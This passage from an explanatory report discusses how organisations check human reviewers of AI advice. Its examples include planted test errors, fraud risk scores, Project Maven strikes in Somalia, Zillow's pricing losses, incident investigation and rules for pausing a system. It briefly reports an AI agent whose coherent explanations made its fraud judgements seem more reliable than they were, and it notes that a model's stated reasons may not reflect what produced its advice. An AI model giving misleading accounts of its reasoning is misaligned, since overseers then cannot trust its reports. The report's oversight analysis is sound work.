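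A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Similarly, Collins argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that in experiments where researchers can observe only disagreement, they can't tell whether people weighed the advice or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

Review times and document views in the log can also help. If the typical review falls from nine minutes to three while the cases stay equally hard, and reviewers open fewer documents, they are probably checking less. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed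 its tests. A manager could look for such shortcuts by checking whether reviewers ever open the record of what the agent actually did.

These measures stop working if managers turn them into targets. A reviewer who has to spend nine minutes on each case can leave it open while doing something else. It is better to examine the figures by team and time of day, and to investigate when they change.

### Planted test cases

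A more direct check is to mix cases where the advice is known to be wrong in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers miss. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors in a month. If they miss a share *m* of such errors and each test is independent, then

chance of no misses in *n* tests = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

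If the true miss rate is 5 per cent, the chance of catching all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. After a perfect score, the office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no more than about 5 per cent, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a miss. If reviewers miss 6 of the 60, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 21 per cent.

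These figures apply to the office as a whole. Each of its 20 reviewers would see only three planted cases, and a reviewer who misses half of all errors would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

One objection is the extra work. At 12.5 minutes each, 60 cases take 12.5 hours, or 0.4 per cent of the office's 3,200 monthly reviewing hours. 300 cases would take about 2 per cent, which is harder to spare in an office already short of time.

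As in trials before launch, planted errors can change the behaviour being tested. If the system makes only 100 real errors a month, adding 60 planted ones raises the total by 60%, so reviewers may search harder than they normally would.

Deception is a more serious objection. Staff who discover secret tests may reasonably feel that managers are trying to trap them, and may start rejecting good advice to be safe. Managers can reduce the deception by announcing that there will be tests, without saying which cases they are, and revealing each one as soon as the reviewer decides. They should also promise not to discipline anyone over a few misses, which are poor evidence about an individual anyway. The cases must be fictional, and the software must prevent them from triggering a real payment, treatment or arrest. Where that isn't possible, reviewers can do the tests in separate practice sessions,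 although they will then know they are being tested.

### How fraud examiners treat risk scores

Government offices that look for fraud need these checks because a risk score affects which cases people examine and how closely. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that examiners in US federal agencies may rely too much on an AI's score or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale, who heads the non-profit Program Integrity Alliance, considers these habits predictable under pressure and wants pilots and audits to cover how people use the tools as well as how accurate the models are.

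That argument concerns design and doesn't measure how often examiners go wrong. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) includes direct testimony from staff who investigate suspicious transactions. Their software rated each alert as high, medium or low risk and left the final decision to them. One person said that a low score "influences me quite a bit". If a low score makes an investigator stop early, it can lead to an omission error, and nobody is likely to complain about a fraud that went unnoticed.

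Written reasons may not help examiners find errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent explained why it departed from a fraud model's score. Its coherent reasoning made its judgements seem more reliable than they were. Examiners therefore need to check the reasons against the claimant's records.

Many organisations are poorly prepared to check AI results and investigate errors. In a survey for its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found that 25 per cent of organisations used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18 per cent in 2024. Only 6 per cent of respondents felt completely confident explaining how such models reach decisions. Three-quarters considered bias or unfairness important when adopting AI, but only 18 per cent said their organisations tested for it.

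A score can also look accurate because examiners check high-scoring claims more carefully. Suppose a group of 1,000 high-scoring claims and a group of 1,000 low-scoring claims each include 100 frauds, so the score does not predict fraud. Examiners spend longer on the high-scoring claims and find 80 of the frauds there, but only 40 in the other group. High-scoring claims then appear twice as likely to be fraudulent, and a model trained on these results will learn the same false pattern. To avoid this, the office can hide the score from examiners on a random sample of claims and give every claim in the sample the same examination.

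False accusations are the other danger. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that government fraud-detection algorithms around the world have wrongly accused thousands of people, causing harms that include bankruptcy and job loss. An office that counts only the fraud it finds would miss this harm, so it should also log how many accusations it later withdrew and how long each took to correct.

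### American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

When an organisation hasn't introduced a system in stages, outsiders may only be able to compare results before and after its introduction. Shabibi (2026) made this comparison for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The news site The Intercept and the conflict monitor Airwars published the analysis on 18 November. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), cites reporting by Katrina Manson that in December 2017 Maven's image recognition reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia.

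Airwars counted alleged American strikes and the civilians reportedly killed in them. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis. The last row is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
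| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance could produce a difference of that size.

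The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

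Strikes began to increase before Maven arrived. According to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined. The looser rules were already in force for roughly the last nine months of the "before" period. The comparison can't show whether those rules also explain the later increase or whether Maven helped the military find enough targets to make full use of them.

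It would be more informative to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi is right that these figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, though they also don't establish that it increased harm, a caveat the analysis includes.

The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reported reply did not address the Somalia figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reported that US Africa Command officials attributed the growing number of strikes to local forces becoming more capable and carrying out more operations.

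Outsiders now have less official information to check. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Businesses can also act on thousands of predictions before learning whether they were right. Zillow Offers, a programme run by the American property website Zillow, bought homes directly from owners and resold them. To make a profit, it had to predict what each home would sell for months later, after any repairs.

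In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

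Zillow was good at estimating current values. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to regulators for 2021, puts the median error of its public estimates at 2.65 per cent for homes on the market and 7.26 per cent for others. But half of all errors are larger than the median, and a home's current value can differ from its price several months later.

When a company buys thousands of homes, errors in the individual estimates largely cancel out, because some are too high and others too low. An error about the whole market doesn't cancel out, because it affects every home in the same direction. Zillow's inventory grew by about 6,650 homes that quarter. At its average selling price for the year, $387,600, those homes would be worth about $2.6 billion, and a forecast 5 per cent too high would cost the company nearly $130 million.

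Even errors that differ from home to home may not cancel out, because owners choose whether to sell. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and the company offers $315,000 for one and $285,000 for the other. Its estimates are right on average, but the first owner will probably accept and the second refuse. Economists call this adverse selection. The Darden business-school case study *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* suggests it as one possible cause of the losses.

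The pandemic had also made the market unusual. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". Zillow's forecasts then proved too pessimistic. The company had expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, but later reported that losses on its homes were lower than expected. According to RISMedia, Barton told an interviewer in February 2022 that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected.

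The programme still did badly, and the part of the company that included it lost $881 million before tax in 2021. The filings don't show whether staff followed forecasts they had reason to doubt, so the case is better evidence of the danger of relying on forecasts in a changing market than of automation bias.

Slow feedback made the danger worse. Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day, so if a home took 120 days to repair and sell, the company would buy about 12,600 more before learning whether it had paid the right price for that one. A business in this position can limit its purchases until enough recent sales have confirmed its forecasts, although it will miss some good deals while it waits.

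### Investigating a harmful decision

After a harmful decision, people often ask first who approved it. An investigator who starts there may never look at the conditions that would lead the next person to make the same mistake. Suppose the benefits office wrongly stopped a family's payments on the system's advice. The office should first restore the payments and save the log, then investigate in this order:

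1. **Data.** Compare every input with its original source, and check its age. The income may belong to someone with a similar name.
2. **Model.** Run the same version again with the original inputs, then with corrected ones. If the advice is still wrong with correct data, the model is at fault.
3. **Display.** Look at the saved screen. Check whether it showed the contrary evidence and the age of the data, or only a red box.
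4. **Workload.** Find out how many cases the reviewer had that day, how long a proper check takes, and whether earlier false alarms had taught people to ignore warnings.
5. **Policy.** Check who set the alarm threshold, whether the rules allowed the reviewer to wait for more evidence, and what happened to people who had rejected advice before.
6. **Operator.** Only then ask whether the reviewer ignored something that a competent colleague would have noticed and could have acted on.

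Several faults may have contributed to an error, so finding one is no reason to stop looking. The investigator can correct them one at a time and see whether the advice or the decision changes. Asking a language model why it gave the advice is no substitute for this test, because its explanation may not match what produced the advice.

An investigator can test the reviewer's decision fairly by giving the same case, with the same screen and time limit, to ten colleagues who don't know what happened. The case should be mixed with ordinary ones so that it doesn't stand out. If seven of the ten also stop the payments, disciplining the reviewer will not prevent the next error. If none do, the reviewer has more to explain, although ten people are too few to settle the matter.

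An investigation would have to separate the software's output from the decisions people made with it, as an attack in Syria shows. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show whether the people inside were fighters. An investigator would need to know what the screen showed, what else the commander knew, how long there was to decide, and what the rules required. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

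Once the benefits office knows the cause, it should search its log for other cases with the same fault. If the system confused two people with similar names, the office can find every decision that relied on a match by name alone and correct those decisions without waiting for appeals.

### When to pause the system

A control room may need to switch off a broken system within minutes. The benefits office also needs rules for a system that still runs but may have become less accurate. It could pause the system when:

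- a decision causes serious or irreversible harm and nobody can yet explain why
- the log stops recording, or the latest audit is too old to rely on
- errors in a regular audit pass a limit that the office set in advance
- reviewers miss too many planted errors to be a useful check.

The audit limit is the number of errors at which the office pauses the system. Suppose the system is normally wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the office audits 100 random cases a week. If the office pauses the system at 10 or more errors, chance alone will cause a needless pause in about 3 per cent of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the true error rate doubles to 10 per cent, there is a 55 per cent chance of a pause in any one week and a 91 per cent chance within three weeks.

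*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* finds that controlling the number of errors does not determine how much money is at risk, since a few errors may involve very large sums. A bank therefore also needs a limit on the value of the transactions its system gets wrong. The paper also favours basing a return to human review on evidence about the particular decisions the system would take over, rather than on one general measure of how much the data has changed.

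A pause can be partial, as when the benefits office suspends its system only for claimants with irregular incomes. A commander could likewise suspend air-strike recommendations for one type of target, such as buildings identified from old records, until someone finds out why a strike went wrong. The person who can order a pause should not lose a bonus or miss a performance target as a result. Before restarting its system, the benefits office should correct the fault, run the failed case again, and pass a fresh audit.
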